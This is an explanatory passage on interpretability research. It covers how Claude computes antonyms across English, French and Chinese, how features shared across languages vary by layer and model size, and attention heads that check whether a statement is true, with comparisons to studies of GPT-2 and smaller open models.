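Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs share three main groups of features, which represent the operation (finding an antonym), the operand ("small") and the language of the prompt. Most features in the first two groups respond to the same idea in many languages.

To see whether the parts are separate, the researchers changed one at a time:

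| Part | Change | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym features replaced by synonym features | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | features for small size replaced by features for heat | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | features that detect one language replaced by those for another | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

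The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between graphs. The synonym swap required unnaturally strong steering, with features set to six times their usual activation, but it began to work at roughly four times in all three languages.

The sharing across languages is incomplete. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The multilingual features for "large" often promote the English word directly, while other languages depend more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output.

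The March 2025 graphs could not show how "small" becomes "large". Kamath and colleagues later found that a limited set of heads performs this step. Query-side features for "opposite" and key-side features for adjectives help these heads attend to the right word. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, Claude began to answer the French prompt with "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect.

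The heads in the antonym circuit match queries with keys, as mover heads do, but their OV circuits seem to change the meaning of what they carry. A name mover copies "Mary" as "Mary", whereas these heads link features for "small" to features for "large". The researchers had suspected that such "opposite heads" existed before they could test the idea. The separation of meaning from language also fits what Feucht and colleagues found for concept-level heads in open models.

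### Languages and model size

To see how widely features are shared across languages, Lindsey and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure, at each layer, the overlap between the features active on paragraphs about many topics and those active on their translations. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. Each model has its own transcoder, so the transcoders may account for some of the difference.

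It would be easy to conclude that GPT-2 is too small for shared features, but its training data are a better explanation. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained GPT-2-style models with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each transcoder feature $f$ by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

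$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is language $l$'s share of the feature's activity. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one divided equally between two languages scores about 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1.

The scores were highest in the middle layers, as with the overlap in Claude. This was true whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training text. A smaller model with four layers did not show this pattern, so the pattern may require a minimum depth or size, but GPT-2 small's 12 layers are enough.

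OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text that was almost all English, so GPT-2 small was unlikely to learn features shared between languages. The GPT-2 studies also used English prompts, which couldn't have shown such features even if they existed. In Harrasse and colleagues' small models, replacing the features for one language with those for another made words in the new language more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. This result doesn't show that the models find antonyms the way Claude does.

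The GPT-2 motifs gave no reason to expect features shared across languages, because they mostly describe how information moves rather than what it represents. Shared features are still compatible with the motifs, since a head that matches concepts can work in any language for which the model has the same features.

### Heads that check a statement

Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues initially assumed that Claude recalls the color of a banana and compares it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

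The "Yes" answer traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" answer to a feature for statements that don't fit. Both features get much of their input from the word "banana", and the inputs don't differ in a way that explains the two answers. Different attention heads carry these inputs, "concordance heads" when the color fits and "discordance heads" when it doesn't.

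QK attributions show how the heads distinguish the two cases. Features for "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the concordance heads' attention score and lower the discordance heads' score. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reverses both effects.

The heads' weights fit this account. If $v$ is an eigenvector of a head's matrix $W_{QK}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then

$$v^{\top} W_{QK}\, v = \lambda\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

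so a positive $\lambda$ means that having $v$ at both positions raises the attention score, and a negative $\lambda$ means that it lowers it. The eigenvalues tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

Kamath and colleagues tested the account on the yellow banana. They raised a "red" feature and lowered a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Claude's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one head could also change the answer. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than the reverse change through the discordance heads. This may be because an answer has to pass several checks to count as right, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

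The same heads help Claude judge whether "18+5=23" is correct. At "23", features for numbers spaced five apart interact with the "5" in the sum. This match favors the concordance heads, and replacing "5" with "6" favors the discordance heads. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that Claude worked out the sum and then compared it with 23. Their method could have missed such a step, and they call their conclusion preliminary.

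### Checking heads in smaller models

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) had already reported related heads in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Its test problems were short worked solutions for how many apples Jane ends up with, in which either the sum or the final answer could be wrong. "Consistency heads" in the lower and middle layers attended strongly when the digits of those two numbers matched.

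This check fails when both numbers have the same wrong value, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly classified only about 12% of prompt pairs with such errors, although it could complete 5 + 8 correctly. The right sum could be read from its activations only in later layers, after the consistency heads had acted. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, the model detected far more of these errors.

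The consistency heads compare two numbers in the prompt, while the heads in Claude compare a color with an object or a result with one of the numbers being added. Both kinds check a statement before, or without, any visible calculation of the answer. This similarity doesn't make them the same mechanism, and Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test the kind of question Claude was given.

The tools probably don't explain why the GPT-2 studies reported no checking heads. Bertolazzi and colleagues found such heads by using edge attribution patching, a faster approximation of ordinary patching, and by looking at where the heads attended. QK attributions added an explanation of which features the heads in Claude compare. The choice of tasks mattered more, since the GPT-2 studies asked the model to continue a text rather than judge it. Model ability may also have mattered. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B, about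 12 times the size of GPT-2 small and trained to follow instructions, handled only about 60% of the ordinary prompt pairs correctly.

GPT-2 small could still have heads that respond to a mismatch, even if it can't use them to answer "Yes" or "No". Researchers could look for them by comparing where its heads attend in plain sentences about yellow and red bananas.

Attention matching plays a different role here than in the GPT-2 circuits. When a name mover matches its query to "Mary", the match selects which word to copy. Claude's checking heads read "banana" in both cases, and the strength of the match determines whether Claude treats the statement as true.
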